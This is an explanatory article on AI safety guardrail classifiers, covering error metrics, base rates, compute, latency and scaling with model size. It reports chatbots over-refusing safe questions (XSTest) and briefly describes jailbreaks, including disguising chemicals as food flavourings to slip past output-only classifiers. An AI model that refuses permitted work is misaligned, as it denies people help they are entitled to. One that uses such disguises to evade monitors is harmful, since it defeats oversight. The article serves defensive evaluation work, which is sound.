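# Resource requirements and accuracy trade-offs of AI safety classifiers and guardrail models

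## What guardrail models do and how their errors are counted

A guardrail model is a classifier that checks whether the text people send to an AI model (the guarded model), or the text it sends back, breaks a safety policy. The policy lists unwanted content, such as fraud, instructions for making weapons, or sexual material involving children. When the classifier flags a text, the software around it can block the request, cut off the answer or send the conversation to a human reviewer. Every check uses computing power, memory and time, and a busy service may run millions of checks a day, so developers look for classifiers that need less of these resources. Such classifiers usually miss more harm or block more harmless requests. The size of this difference depends heavily on how one counts the errors, and the usual benchmark scores are a poor guide to how a classifier will perform in a service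 where almost every request is harmless.

Developers also train most chatbots to refuse some requests on their own. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) documented chatbots that mistakenly refused plainly safe questions because a word in them sounded dangerous. A guardrail model is separate from the chatbot it guards, so an operator can replace or adjust it without changing the chatbot. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) describes the guardrail as a function that either passes the chatbot's output through or removes it.

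Developers add this second component because attacks can defeat refusal training. The usual attack is a jailbreak, a prompt worded so that the model answers something it would normally refuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, cites the weakness of current refusal training as its reason for monitoring requests separately.

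A refusal by the guardrail and a refusal by the model can look the same to a user. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) point out in *0%, 45%, or 99%* that evaluators can still count them separately, because a guardrail that blocks a prompt replaces the model's reply with a fixed message, so no prompt can draw both refusals. Published safety figures for guarded systems usually give only the combined count. Operators need the separate counts to know what the guardrail adds for the resources it uses.

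### Input, output and exchange

An input classifier reads the prompt before the guarded model processes it. One argument for checking at this stage is that blocking a prompt early saves the cost of generating an answer, according to *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison that the testing company Artificial Analysis ran with the chip maker NVIDIA. An output classifier reads the reply and can catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking question. Some products use only one of the two.

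Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, placed an input classifier and an output classifier around a model at the AI company Anthropic. They expected neither to be perfect and used them together so that each would catch some of what the other missed. The output classifier produces a new score at every token (a word or piece of a word) as the model writes its reply, and the system stops the reply as soon as one score passes a set limit.

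A classifier that reads only the reply can miss harmful content disguised with code words. For instance, an attacker can tell the model to refer to chemicals as food flavourings, so that the reply looks harmless to anyone who has not seen the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's follow-up, closed this gap with an exchange classifier, which judges the reply together with the prompt. It first reads the prompt alone, then keeps scoring the reply as the guarded model writes it.

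### From a score to a decision

Inside, most guardrail models produce a number, usually between 0 and 1, that rises with the likelihood of harm. The operator chooses a threshold, and the system flags every item whose score lies above it:

flag(*x*) = 1 if *s*(*x*) > τ, otherwise 0

Here *s*(*x*) is the score of item *x* and τ is the threshold. Some classifiers instead write a verdict, such as "safe" or "unsafe". A verdict alone gives the operator no threshold to adjust, but engineers can often recover a score from the probability that the model assigned to the verdict word. Other classifiers return several scores. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier with 14 scores, one for each category of harm, so that a team can set a different threshold for each.

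Any decision has one of four outcomes. The classifier flags a harmful item (a true positive, TP) or misses it (a false negative, FN); it flags a harmless item (a false positive, FP) or lets it through (a true negative, TN). The standard measures are ratios of these counts:

- **Recall**, or the true positive rate, is the share of harmful items that the classifier catches: TP / (TP + FN).
- **False positive rate** is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags: FP / (FP + TN). Some sources report specificity, which is one minus this rate.
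- **Precision** is the share of flags that are right: TP / (TP + FP).
- **F1** is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It stays low if either of them is low.

Lowering the threshold makes a guardrail model catch more harmful text but also flag more harmless text. The best threshold depends on the product. Artificial Analysis suggests a permissive setting for consumer chat and creative tools, where needless refusals drive people away, and a restrictive one for clinical tools and child safety, where a single miss may be unacceptable.

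Researchers can describe a classifier without fixing a threshold by drawing its receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under this curve, or AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect classifier has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

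### Rare harm in heavy traffic

In an invented example, a service receives a million requests, 100 of them harmful. Its guardrail model has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, so it catches 90 of the harmful requests. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so the service blocks roughly eleven harmless requests for every harmful one. Only 90 of the roughly 1,090 flags are correct, which gives a precision of about 8% and an F1 of 0.15.

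On a benchmark of 1,000 items, half of them harmful, the same classifier catches 450 of the 500 harmful items and raises half a false alarm on average. Its precision is 99.9% and its F1 is 0.95. These scores are higher than before only because the base rate, the share of items that are harmful, has risen from one in 10,000 to one in two.

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, give the general formula. With π for the base rate, TPR for recall and FPR for the false positive rate,

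precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

The table applies it to three imaginary classifiers, all with a recall of 90%.

| Share of items that are harmful | Precision at 5% false positive rate | at 1% | at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94.7% | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| 7% | 57.5% | 87.1% | 98.5% |
| 1% | 15.4% | 47.6% | 90.1% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 8.3% |

The three have similar F1 scores on the balanced benchmark, from 0.92 for the worst to 0.95 for the best. But on the million requests, the worst would raise about 50,000 false alarms and the best about 1,000.

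Security researchers have known about this problem since at least 2000, when Stefan Axelsson argued that useful detection of network intrusions needs a low false alarm rate as well as a high catch rate (Erbacher, 2022, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*). Evaluators have been slow to apply this. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked AI agents. In the test sets that contained both normal and anomalous samples, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples, and none of the eleven evaluations varied that share.

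The ROC curve does not show the problem either. It plots recall, which is calculated only from harmful items, against the false positive rate, which is calculated only from harmless ones, so the curve is the same at any base rate. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) describes a hypothetical defence that screens 100,000 interactions and always catches 90% of attacks. Its precision varies more than tenfold with the base rate, while its AUROC stays the same.

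The area also gives almost no weight to the thresholds that a busy service would use. False positive rates between 0 and 0.1% take up a thousandth of the horizontal axis, so a classifier that caught nothing in that range and everything beyond it would still have an AUROC of 0.999. Recall at a fixed, low false positive rate is more useful. Ovalle and colleagues report recall with at most 5% of safe items flagged, and found that classifiers with nearly equal F1 can differ widely on it. Their limit suits the review of stored conversations, where a false alarm takes up some of a reviewer's time, but it would be far too loose for a classifier that blocks live requests.

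Developers of production systems set their thresholds with the same priority. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimises a weighted sum of errors. They gave false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50 and misses a weight of 5, because harmful requests are so rare. False alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions got a weight of only 2, since the team accepts occasional mistakes there. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated their exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT.

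A classifier's block rate, the share of traffic it blocks, is easy to log, but it is not an error rate. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a paper on a production system for AI agents, requires labeled examples for estimating false positives or false negatives. In the invented service above, for example, the block rate is 0.109%, close to the false positive rate, because nearly everything the classifier blocks is harmless. A classifier that blocked 1,090 requests at random would have the same block rate.

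The share of real traffic that is harmful depends on what the policy counts as harm. In *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of chatbot conversations from five platforms, between 6.8% and 9.7% of conversations contain toxic user messages, depending on the detector. Narrower categories are much rarer. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes conversations that raise concerns about psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking as "extremely rare", enough that small changes in measurement method noticeably change the reported numbers. Operators seldom know the base rate precisely, and a precision figure is hard to interpret without the base rate used to calculate it.

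### Test sets and distribution shift

Three public test sets recur in the literature on guardrail models.

- **WildGuardTest**, from Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, measures the detection of harmful prompts, harmful replies and refusals on 1,725 synthetic prompt-reply pairs with human labels, covering both direct requests and jailbreaks.
- **ToxicChat**, from Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ToxicChat*, measures the detection of toxic prompts on 10,166 real messages to a public demo of the chatbot Vicuna, of which 7.1% are toxic and 1.75% are jailbreak attempts.
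- **XSTest** measures over-refusal with 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, and 200 unsafe counterparts, such as one about killing a person.

About 44% of the prompts in the published breakdown of WildGuardTest are harmful (754 harmful, 945 harmless), and the share in XSTest is the same. ToxicChat is closer to real traffic, but its share of 7% is still 700 times the base rate in the invented example.

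The sets are also too small to measure very low false positive rates. On 945 harmless prompts, a classifier with a true rate of 0.1% would raise about one false alarm on average, and it has a 39% chance of raising none. Even if it raises none, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its true rate is below roughly 0.3%. The labels are uncertain too, because the three people who labelled each WildGuardTest item agreed only moderately on whether prompts were harmful (Fleiss' kappa of 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). At a false positive rate of 0.1%, labelling mistakes could easily outnumber the classifier's mistakes.

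The false positive rate also depends on which harmless items are tested. XSTest uses harmless prompts that look unsafe, so its false positive rate will normally be higher than the rate on everyday requests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* similarly warns that error rates on its own deliberately difficult tests "are not representative of average production traffic". A benchmark can also understate false positives. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) found that a low rate of false blocking on one benchmark did not carry over to other legitimate requests on the same topics. Operators therefore need to know the false positive rate on the harmless traffic of their own service.

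Distribution shift is a difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it is used on. A change in the base rate alone affects precision but not recall or the false positive rate, while a change in the texts themselves can affect all three. In an early case, Lin and colleagues found that detectors trained on social media posts did poorly on chatbot prompts, because people state opinions on social media but ask chatbots questions and give them instructions, and the toxicity is often implicit. Familiar test sets can hide such weaknesses. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that guardrail models did worse on newly written prompts than on public ones, which could be due to either overfitting to the benchmarks or test items leaking into the training data.

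Some researchers now deliberately test classifiers on data that differs from the training data. Kramár and colleagues trained on short prompts but also tested on very long ones, and they took ordinary traffic from different Google products for training and testing. Abbasi and colleagues found that changing domains can also make a threshold unreliable. A threshold fixed on training data can produce far more false alarms, or far more misses, when the detector is used in a new domain.

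Ovalle and colleagues therefore advise teams to treat the default threshold as a starting point and choose their own using a labelled sample of their conversations. The advice is sound, but such a sample is better for estimating the false positive rate than for measuring recall. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 10,000 contains about one harmful request. A sample that size is enough to estimate the false positive rate roughly, but measuring recall would take a far larger one or a separate collection of harmful examples, which may not resemble what attackers really send.

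## Compute, memory and waiting time of a single check

The compute, memory and time a check needs depend mainly on the size of the guardrail model, the length of the text it reads and the number of tokens it writes. Most guardrail models are language models, so engineers can estimate these requirements as they would for any other language model. A model's size is its number of parameters, or weights, the learned numbers that it multiplies with the text. Guardrail models range from a few hundred million parameters (0.3B is 300 million) to 120 billion.

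Compute comes first. Pope, Douglas and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference*, count one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token. For a model of *N* parameters and a text of *T* tokens,

operations ≈ 2 × *N* × *T*

A 1,000-token prompt therefore requires about 0.6 trillion operations with a 0.3B guardrail model and 16 trillion with an 8B one. The rule leaves out the attention mechanism, which relates each token to the earlier ones and adds little computation for short texts.

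The memory needed is

memory ≈ *N* × bytes per weight + cache

At 16 bits (2 bytes) per weight, the 8B model takes 16 GB and the 0.3B model 0.6 GB. Quantisation stores the weights with fewer bits, and at 4 bits the models take 4 GB and 0.15 GB. The cache holds intermediate results for the text so far, so the model doesn't have to recompute them for every token it writes. Each layer keeps two vectors per token, a key and a value, as *SARATHI* (2023) describes. With 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits, a 1,000-token prompt fills about 0.5 GB. Many newer models share keys and values within a layer and need a quarter of that or less. This is little for one check, but each text the model handles at the same time needs its own cache.

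### Reading the prompt and writing the verdict

A language model works in two phases. In prefill it reads the whole input in parallel, and in decoding it writes its output one token at a time. *Decode-Branch Transformers* (2026) gives a lower bound for the time of either phase:

time ≥ the larger of (operations ÷ compute speed) and (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

Nvidia's A100, an older data-centre GPU used in several guardrail tests, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second and moves 2,039 GB per second to and from memory, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023). In prefill, the GPU loads each weight once and uses it for all 1,000 tokens. For the 8B model, the arithmetic takes 51 ms and loading the weights takes 8 ms, so the arithmetic limits prefill speed.

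In decoding the balance reverses. Every new token depends on the one before it and has to pass through all the weights again, so each token costs at least one full reading of the weights from memory. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) puts this as a formula:

time per written token ≈ bytes of all weights ÷ memory bandwidth

Reading the 8B model's 16-bit weights from memory takes about 8 ms for each generated token. The arithmetic for one token takes 0.05 ms, so the GPU's arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

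Prefill also produces the first output token, so a guardrail model that outputs a single token needs no further decoding. One that outputs 100 tokens must read its weights from memory 99 more times. The table gives the resulting minimum times on an A100.

| | 0.3B, 16 bits | 0.3B, 4 bits | 8B, 16 bits | 8B, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory for the weights | 0.6 GB | 0.15 GB | 16 GB | 4 GB |
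| One reading of the weights | 0.3 ms | 0.07 ms | 7.8 ms | 2.0 ms |
| 1,000-token prompt, one-token verdict | 1.9 ms | 1.9 ms | 51 ms | 51 ms |
| Same prompt, 100 written tokens | 31 ms | 9 ms | 830 ms | 245 ms |

The 4-bit columns are for a GPU that converts the weights back to 16 bits before it calculates, as is common. In that case, quantisation saves memory and speeds up long answers, but a one-token verdict on a long prompt takes as long as it does with 16-bit weights.

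For prompts shorter than about 153 tokens, the A100 takes longer to load the weights than to do the arithmetic. It can do about 153 operations in the time it takes to load one byte, and with 16-bit weights, each byte of weights is used in one operation per token. An 8B model therefore needs at least 8 ms for a 20-token message and about the same for a 150-token one.

Real systems are slower than these minimums. Pope and colleagues reached 76% of peak speed in prefill with a very large model and large batches. *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (2026) found that an 8B model uses less of the GPU when it processes only a few prompts at once.

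*RealGuard* (2026) timed many guardrail models under the same conditions. Its results for three 8B models show that checks take longer when the model writes more tokens. Llama Guard 3, from Meta, wrote 3 tokens per check and took 29 ms. Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team, wrote 12 tokens and took 64 ms. GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before the verdict, wrote 285 tokens and took 792 ms. Across the three, each additional token added around 3 ms.

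A guardrail model usually reads a policy as well as the user's text, and the policy can be much longer. *Persona Guardrail* describes a production system at Uber in which instructions and policy make up about 93% of the input tokens. These are the same for every request, so the system stores their cache once and reuses it. For a 1,000-token input, this would leave 70 tokens to read and, by the formulas above, cut the minimum time for an 8B model from 51 ms to 8 ms. The system also rejects inputs over a set length before they reach the GPU, so that a few long texts don't slow down other requests. About 2.1% of Uber's traffic exceeds this limit and gets no verdict from the model, while the guardrail wrongly blocks less than 1% of legitimate requests.

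### Overhead relative to the guarded model

Operators often express the compute of a safeguard as a percentage of what the guarded model uses. From the rule of 2*N* operations per token, it is

overhead ≈ (*N*_guard × *T*_guard) ÷ (*N*_main × *T*_main) × 100%

where *T* is the number of tokens that each model processes. If both process the same text once, only the sizes matter. An 8B guardrail model adds 11% to a 70B model and 100% to another 8B model, while a 0.3B one adds 0.4% and 4%. A second reading of the text doubles these figures. Policy text also counts if the system does not cache it, and with Uber's proportions the guardrail would process about 14 tokens for each token from the user.

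A published overhead therefore applies only to the classifier and guarded model for which it was measured. Sharma and colleagues reported that their two classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the guarded model. If the guarded model needed half as much compute, the same classifiers would add 47%. A larger classifier also increases the overhead. Cunningham and colleagues judged replies with a larger model than the earlier system used, and this alone increased the safeguard's compute by about 50%.

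Small guardrail models take more time than their share of the operations suggests. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) timed guardrail models that score a reply while the main model writes it. The 8B version took 9.5 ms per decision and the 0.3B version 2.4 ms, so a model 27 times smaller was only four times faster. This is probably because the GPU takes a fixed time to start each layer's calculations, however small they are. A decision by the 0.3B model took 24% of the time an 8B chatbot needs for one token, although the model is only 4% of the chatbot's size.

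The delay that users notice is a separate quantity again. *ADTGuard* (2026) computes it from the mean time of a request with and without the guardrail:

latency overhead = (*T*_guarded ÷ *T*_base − 1) × 100%

NVIDIA's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications* reports how much latency guardrails added to a company chatbot built on a 70B model. The average response took 0.91 seconds without guardrails and 1.29 seconds when an 8B guardrail model checked both the input and the output. The guardrail model thus increased response time by 42%, though it is only 11% of the size of the chatbot's model. Adding jailbreak detection and a check for off-topic requests brought the average to 1.44 seconds.

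A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its weights into groups, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Its compute depends on the number of active parameters, but its memory depends on the total, because the next token may use any expert. Uber's guardrail has 30B parameters, of which about 3B are active. In a comparison at 8 bits per weight, it had a median latency of 95 ms, compared with 170 ms for an ordinary 8B model, but its weights take up about 30 GB of memory rather than 8 GB.

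The guarded model can also be a mixture of experts, which increases the guardrail's relative compute. A dense 8B guardrail has about a quarter as many weights as a chatbot with 30B total and 3B active parameters, but it would use about 270% of the chatbot's compute per token. Overhead estimates should therefore use active parameters for both models.

### Batches, queues and slow requests

Decoding leaves most of the arithmetic units idle, so a server can process several requests together as a batch. It reads the weights once for the whole batch, which greatly reduces the GPU time per request. The benefit is smaller for a guardrail model that reads a long prompt and answers with one token, because processing the prompt already keeps the arithmetic units busy. A batch of eight 1,000-token prompts would occupy an A100 running an 8B model for at least 410 ms, and each of the eight users would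 wait that long.

Smaller jobs gain more from batching. *EdgeServing* (2026) found that raising the batch size for image classifiers from 1 to 10 increased latency only two- to threefold, so the compute time per image fell by 70% to 80%. Operators of guardrail models face the same choice between using less compute per check and getting each result sooner.

Requests also arrive irregularly. When several come at once, some have to queue, and an average hides these long waits. Engineers therefore report the median, which half of the requests stay under, and the p99 latency, which 99% stay under. In Uber's load test on one GPU, the median rose from 19 to 25 ms and the p99 from 77 to 104 ms as traffic increased from 5 to 50 requests per second. The p99 passed 100 ms at 30 requests per second, although the GPU was never more than 65% busy. An operator who wants to keep the slowest requests fast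 therefore has to pay for hardware that sits partly idle.

Only 1% of checks take longer than the p99 latency, but a conversation with many checks is more likely to include a slow one. A ten-turn conversation with an input and an output check on each turn involves 20 checks. If delays are independent, the chance that at least one exceeds the p99 is 18%.

Even a very small classifier can take much longer on some requests than on most. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) tested logistic regression on top of a small text-embedding model and measured a median latency of 41 ms and a p99 of 326 ms. The p99 comes from 100 prompts, so one or two slow ones determine it. The mean can also be far from the latency of nearly every request. In *Gate AI* (2026), a commercial system that sends about a tenth of requests to a second analysis, the mean is 104 ms, but 90% of requests finish within 60 ms and the slowest 5%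 take more than 570 ms.

Calling a model over a network adds delay. Uber's engineers tried models from OpenAI and Anthropic through their public APIs and found that network and serving overhead kept the models from reliably answering within 100 ms, so the engineers chose models they could run on their own machines.

### Which checks delay the user

A service can avoid delay from an input check by starting the guardrail and the guarded model at the same time and holding back the reply until the verdict arrives, as Artificial Analysis notes. The user waits longer only if the check finishes after the guarded model's first token is ready. *HE-Guardrail* (2026), which concerns models that work on encrypted text, gives an extreme case. With Llama Guard on a second GPU, the verdict was always ready before the guarded model had finished its 200-token reply, so the check added no latency, though it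 still used compute and memory on that GPU.

Running the guardrail and the guarded model in parallel wastes compute on prompts that the guardrail then blocks, but the amount is negligible on ordinary traffic. The service in the earlier invented example blocks 0.109% of its requests, so checking prompts first would save about a thousandth of its generation compute.

Running a check in parallel with the guarded model is riskier when the model can take actions. An agent might book a ride or send a message before the check finishes, and blocking its final reply would not undo that. In Uber's system, the input check has to finish before the agent starts, and the output check has to finish before the user sees the response. Both checks add to the waiting time, so the engineers set a limit of 100 ms that 90% of calls must meet.

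An output check can only begin once the model has produced some text. A service that normally shows replies as the model writes them may have to hold text back until the classifier has checked it.

### Why published latencies disagree

Published times for the same guardrail model differ by a factor of 20 or more. Aman Arora, a machine-learning engineer, timed single requests to Qwen3Guard behind a web endpoint. The 0.6B version took about 1.0 to 1.2 seconds and the 4B version took 1.4 seconds, a delay Arora considers hard to justify for most products (*An Introduction to Real-Time Guardrails using Qwen3Guard*, 2025). *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, ran the same models directly on an A100 and measured 0.2 to 0.3 seconds. *RealGuard* reports 33 and 54 ms. The times that *ReasoningShield* (2025) and *Protect* (2025) report for WildGuard, a 7B guardrail model, differ even more.

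| Guardrail model | Reported time | Conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 1,020–1,180 ms | Web endpoint, one request at a time | Arora |
| | 225 ms | A100, general-purpose software | *BabelSafe* |
| | 33 ms | Per input, in batches of 8 | *RealGuard* |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 1,390–1,420 ms | Web endpoint, one request at a time | Arora |
| | 318 ms | A100, general-purpose software | *BabelSafe* |
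| | 54 ms | Per input, in batches of 8 | *RealGuard* |
| WildGuard 7B | 1,490 ms | General-purpose software, 18 written tokens | *ReasoningShield* |
| | 74 ms | Per input, in batches of 8, 21 written tokens | *RealGuard* |
| | 22 ms (median) | H100, fast serving software, at most 2 written tokens | *Protect* |

Running the model can account for only a little of the second that Arora measured. The 0.6B model should need less than 10 ms on an A100 to read the test prompt and write a dozen tokens. Arora also found that the A100 was no faster than the A10G, a cheaper GPU with less than a third of the A100's memory bandwidth, and attributed this to the small batch. But decoding speed for a single request depends on memory bandwidth, so the A100 should have been clearly faster if reading the weights were the bottleneck. Most of the time probably went to the network and the serving software. A developer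 who puts a guardrail behind a simple web endpoint could still realistically see similar delays. Arora's endpoint also took 19 to 39 seconds to answer when it first had to load the model, a delay known as a cold start.

Some of the low figures may understate the waiting time. *RealGuard* reports time "per input at batch size 8", which appears to be the time for a batch divided by eight. If so, a user whose request was in the batch would have waited up to eight times as long, or about 265 ms for the smallest Qwen3Guard. *Protect* stopped each model after two tokens, but WildGuard normally writes a much longer answer.

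*GuardReasoner* (2025) shows most clearly how a reported time per query can differ from waiting time. It reports 36 ms per query for its 8B model, which writes about 260 tokens each time. Writing them requires reading 16 GB of weights 260 times, which takes over a second even on the H100 used in the tests, a GPU with about 1.6 times the A100's memory bandwidth. The 36 ms must therefore be the total time of a large test divided by the number of queries. That average is useful for estimating the cost of running the model, but a single check takes much longer.

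*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reuses such figures. It compares GuardReasoner's times with its own, which were measured one request at a time, and calls the comparison fair because both used an H100. It also lists up to 78 GB of memory for GuardReasoner, but GuardReasoner's developers had set the serving software to use 95% of the GPU's memory, and the weights of an 8B model need only 16 GB.

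Relative speed-ups also depend on batch size. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) found its classifier 133 times faster than a reasoning version when both handled one request at a time, but only 23 times faster in batches of 50.

A fair measurement of latency should therefore state:

- the GPU, the number of bits per weight and the serving software;
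- the number of tokens read and written, including policy text, and how much of it was already in the cache;
- the batch size and the number of requests per second, and whether the result is one request's wait or a total divided by the number of requests;
- where the clock starts and stops, and so whether the time includes the network, the queue and cold starts;
- the median and the p99, with the number of requests behind them;
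- the recall and false positive rate at exactly the same settings.

Some recent papers do much of this. *ADTGuard* lists the steps it times and those it leaves out, such as model loading and network traffic. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) discards warm-up runs and compares times only at equal batch sizes. *PGuard* (2026) keeps eight requests running at once and alternates runs with and without the guardrail on the same machine, which also shows how much the guardrail slows the guarded model.

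Artificial Analysis timed 450 prompts per model, one at a time, after 20 warm-up requests, and kept the prompts and output limits from its accuracy test. Most of its comparisons are therefore fair, except those with OpenAI's moderation service, which it could reach only over the network, while it timed the other models on the machines that ran them. It reports averages on an otherwise idle server, so an operator would need a load test like Uber's to learn how long the slowest requests take in a busy service.

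## How accuracy changes with model size

The compute a guardrail model needs grows in proportion to its parameter count, but its accuracy grows much more slowly. On English text, models reach most of the gain by about 4B parameters, while accuracy in languages that are rare in the training data is still rising at 8B. Training data and where the line between safe and unsafe is drawn often matter more than size, so a 0.6B model can outscore a 27B model.

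### Sizes within one family

The clearest evidence comes from developers who trained several sizes of a model in the same way. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), by Alibaba's Qwen team, compares versions with 0.6B, 4B and 8B parameters, trained on the same 1.19 million labelled prompts and replies. Qwen3Guard labels text as "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe". The table gives average F1 in percent. For each test set, "controversial" was counted as either safe or unsafe, whichever gave the better score.

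| Test sets | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English prompts (7 sets) | 88.1 | 89.3 | 90.0 |
| English replies (7 sets) | 82.0 | 83.7 | 83.9 |
| Chinese prompts (3 sets) | 80.8 | 84.6 | 85.1 |
| Chinese replies (4 sets) | 84.9 | 87.3 | 87.1 |
| Prompts in 40 languages | 74.8 | 81.6 | 85.0 |
| Replies in 17 languages | 74.2 | 78.1 | 77.6 |

The 8B model does 13 times as much arithmetic per token as the 0.6B model and scores 1.9 points higher on English prompts. The gain from 4B to 8B is probably even smaller than the table suggests, because the Qwen team gives two scores for the 4B model on WildGuardTest, 85.6 and 88.4, and used the lower one in the average. *RealGuard* reran the model and got 89.2. With the team's 88.4, the 4B average would be 89.7, only 0.3 points behind the 8B model.

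Averages also understate the benefit of size, because easy test sets leave little room for improvement. All three models score at least 98.7 on two of the English prompt sets, SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench. On ToxicChat, F1 rises from 77.7 at 0.6B to 82.8 at 4B and stays there at 8B. The same plateau appeared in the rerun.

The accuracy of GuardReasoner, a reasoning model, levels off at a similar size. *RealGuard* reports GuardReasoner's F1 on prompts as 77.6 at 1B, 80.8 at 3B and 81.0 at 8B. On a separate collection of adversarial prompts, the 3B version scores 94.0 and the 8B version 93.6. Differences this small may be due to chance, since the prompt scores of *RealGuard*'s own 3B and 8B models had standard deviations of 0.9 and 0.7 points across three training runs that differed only in random seed.

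OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares two larger models that read a written policy and reason about whether a text breaks it. Both have an F1 of 82.9 on OpenAI's older moderation test set. On ToxicChat, the 20B model scores slightly higher, at 79.9 against 79.3 for the 120B model. OpenAI's internal test is harder because an answer counts as right only if the model judges the text correctly under several policies at once. On that test, the 120B model scores 46.3% and the 20B model 43.6%.

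Specialised training made a much larger difference on that test than model size. The general-purpose models from which OpenAI made the two classifiers scored 32.5% and 32.1%, so the training added 14 and 11 points, while the sixfold difference in size added less than 3 points. The two classifiers also differ less in compute than in size. Both are mixtures of experts, with about 5.1B active parameters in the 120B model and 3.6B in the 20B model. The main drawback of the larger model is its memory use. The 20B model fits on a GPU with 16 GB, as TechInformed reports from its model card, and the 120B model has about six times as many weights to store.

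ShieldGemma, a family of models that Google released in 2024, showed the same pattern earlier. In the Qwen team's tests on English prompts, the 9B version scored 70.4 and the 27B version scored 70.0. The 27B version did better on English replies, scoring 65.9 against 62.2 for the 9B.

### Languages with little training data

Size helps most in languages that the training data covers thinly. The Qwen team tested prompts on RTP-LX, a collection of toxic and harmless prompts in many languages. With "controversial" counted as unsafe throughout, the scores were:

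| Language | Share of training data | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 21.9% | 90.2 | 91.6 | 92.1 |
| Chinese | 26.6% | 85.2 | 88.4 | 90.6 |
| Arabic | 4.7% | 75.7 | 84.8 | 88.4 |
| 30 less common languages (average) | small | 72.2 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

From the smallest model to the largest, accuracy rises by 1.9 points in English and 11.7 points in the 30 less common languages. About a third of the 11.7-point gain comes between 4B and 8B, where English accuracy hardly changes. The Qwen team attributes the wide language coverage to the underlying general-purpose Qwen3 models. A larger base model has probably learned more of a less common language before safety training begins, so it can apply training examples in English or Chinese to that language.

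ShieldGemma's multilingual score on the same prompts rose from 55.4 at 9B to 61.4 at 27B, which was also a larger gain than in English. OpenAI has not published its classifiers' moderation accuracy by language, but it tested both models on a multilingual exam of general knowledge, where the 120B model scored 3 points higher in German and 9 points higher in Swahili.

Replies are an exception. Across 17 languages, Qwen3Guard's F1 on replies rises by 4 points from the 0.6B model to the 4B model and then falls slightly. The reply test has fewer rare languages than the prompt test, which may explain part of the difference between replies and prompts.

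### How label conventions change the scores

Definitions of harmful content differ between developers and test sets, and this can change a classifier's measured accuracy more than a tenfold increase in model size does. The Qwen team noticed the problem during training, when doubling the share of safe examples made a model more permissive about borderline texts. The team then trained models on different mixtures and labeled texts "controversial" when the models disagreed about them. Operators can run the finished classifier in strict mode, which treats these texts as unsafe, or in loose mode, which treats them as safe, much like choosing between two thresholds on a classifier's output.

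Each mode suits different test sets. On ToxicChat, the 8B model has an F1 of 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On Aegis, which has a stricter policy, it scores 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. When the same mode is used for all seven English prompt sets, the 8B model averages about 86 in either mode, compared with the published 90.0, and the 0.6B model averages about 85. Choosing the mode separately for each test set therefore raises the 8B model's average by almost 4 points, roughly twice its gain from being 13 times larger than the 0.6B model.

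The choice between strict and loose mode matters even more outside English. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), which introduces a competing family of guardrail models, lists Qwen3Guard's average F1 on multilingual prompts in both modes. The 4B version scores 84.1 in strict mode and 64.2 in loose mode. The smallest YuFeng-XGuard model, with 0.6B parameters, scores 80.8, which is about 3 points worse than the 4B model in strict mode but 17 points better than it in loose mode. On replies, the 4B model scores higher in loose mode (82.6) than in strict mode (79.1), and the 0.6B model falls between them at 80.7.

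*CHILLGuard* (2026) shows a similar effect on a new Chinese test set. In one group of harm categories, the 0.6B Qwen3Guard averaged 51.4 in loose mode and 71.8 in strict mode. The 4B version averaged 4.5 points higher than the 0.6B one in strict mode. In loose mode, it did worse than the 0.6B one in at least three of the group's five categories, so the extra parameters did not make up for using a mode that didn't suit the test set.

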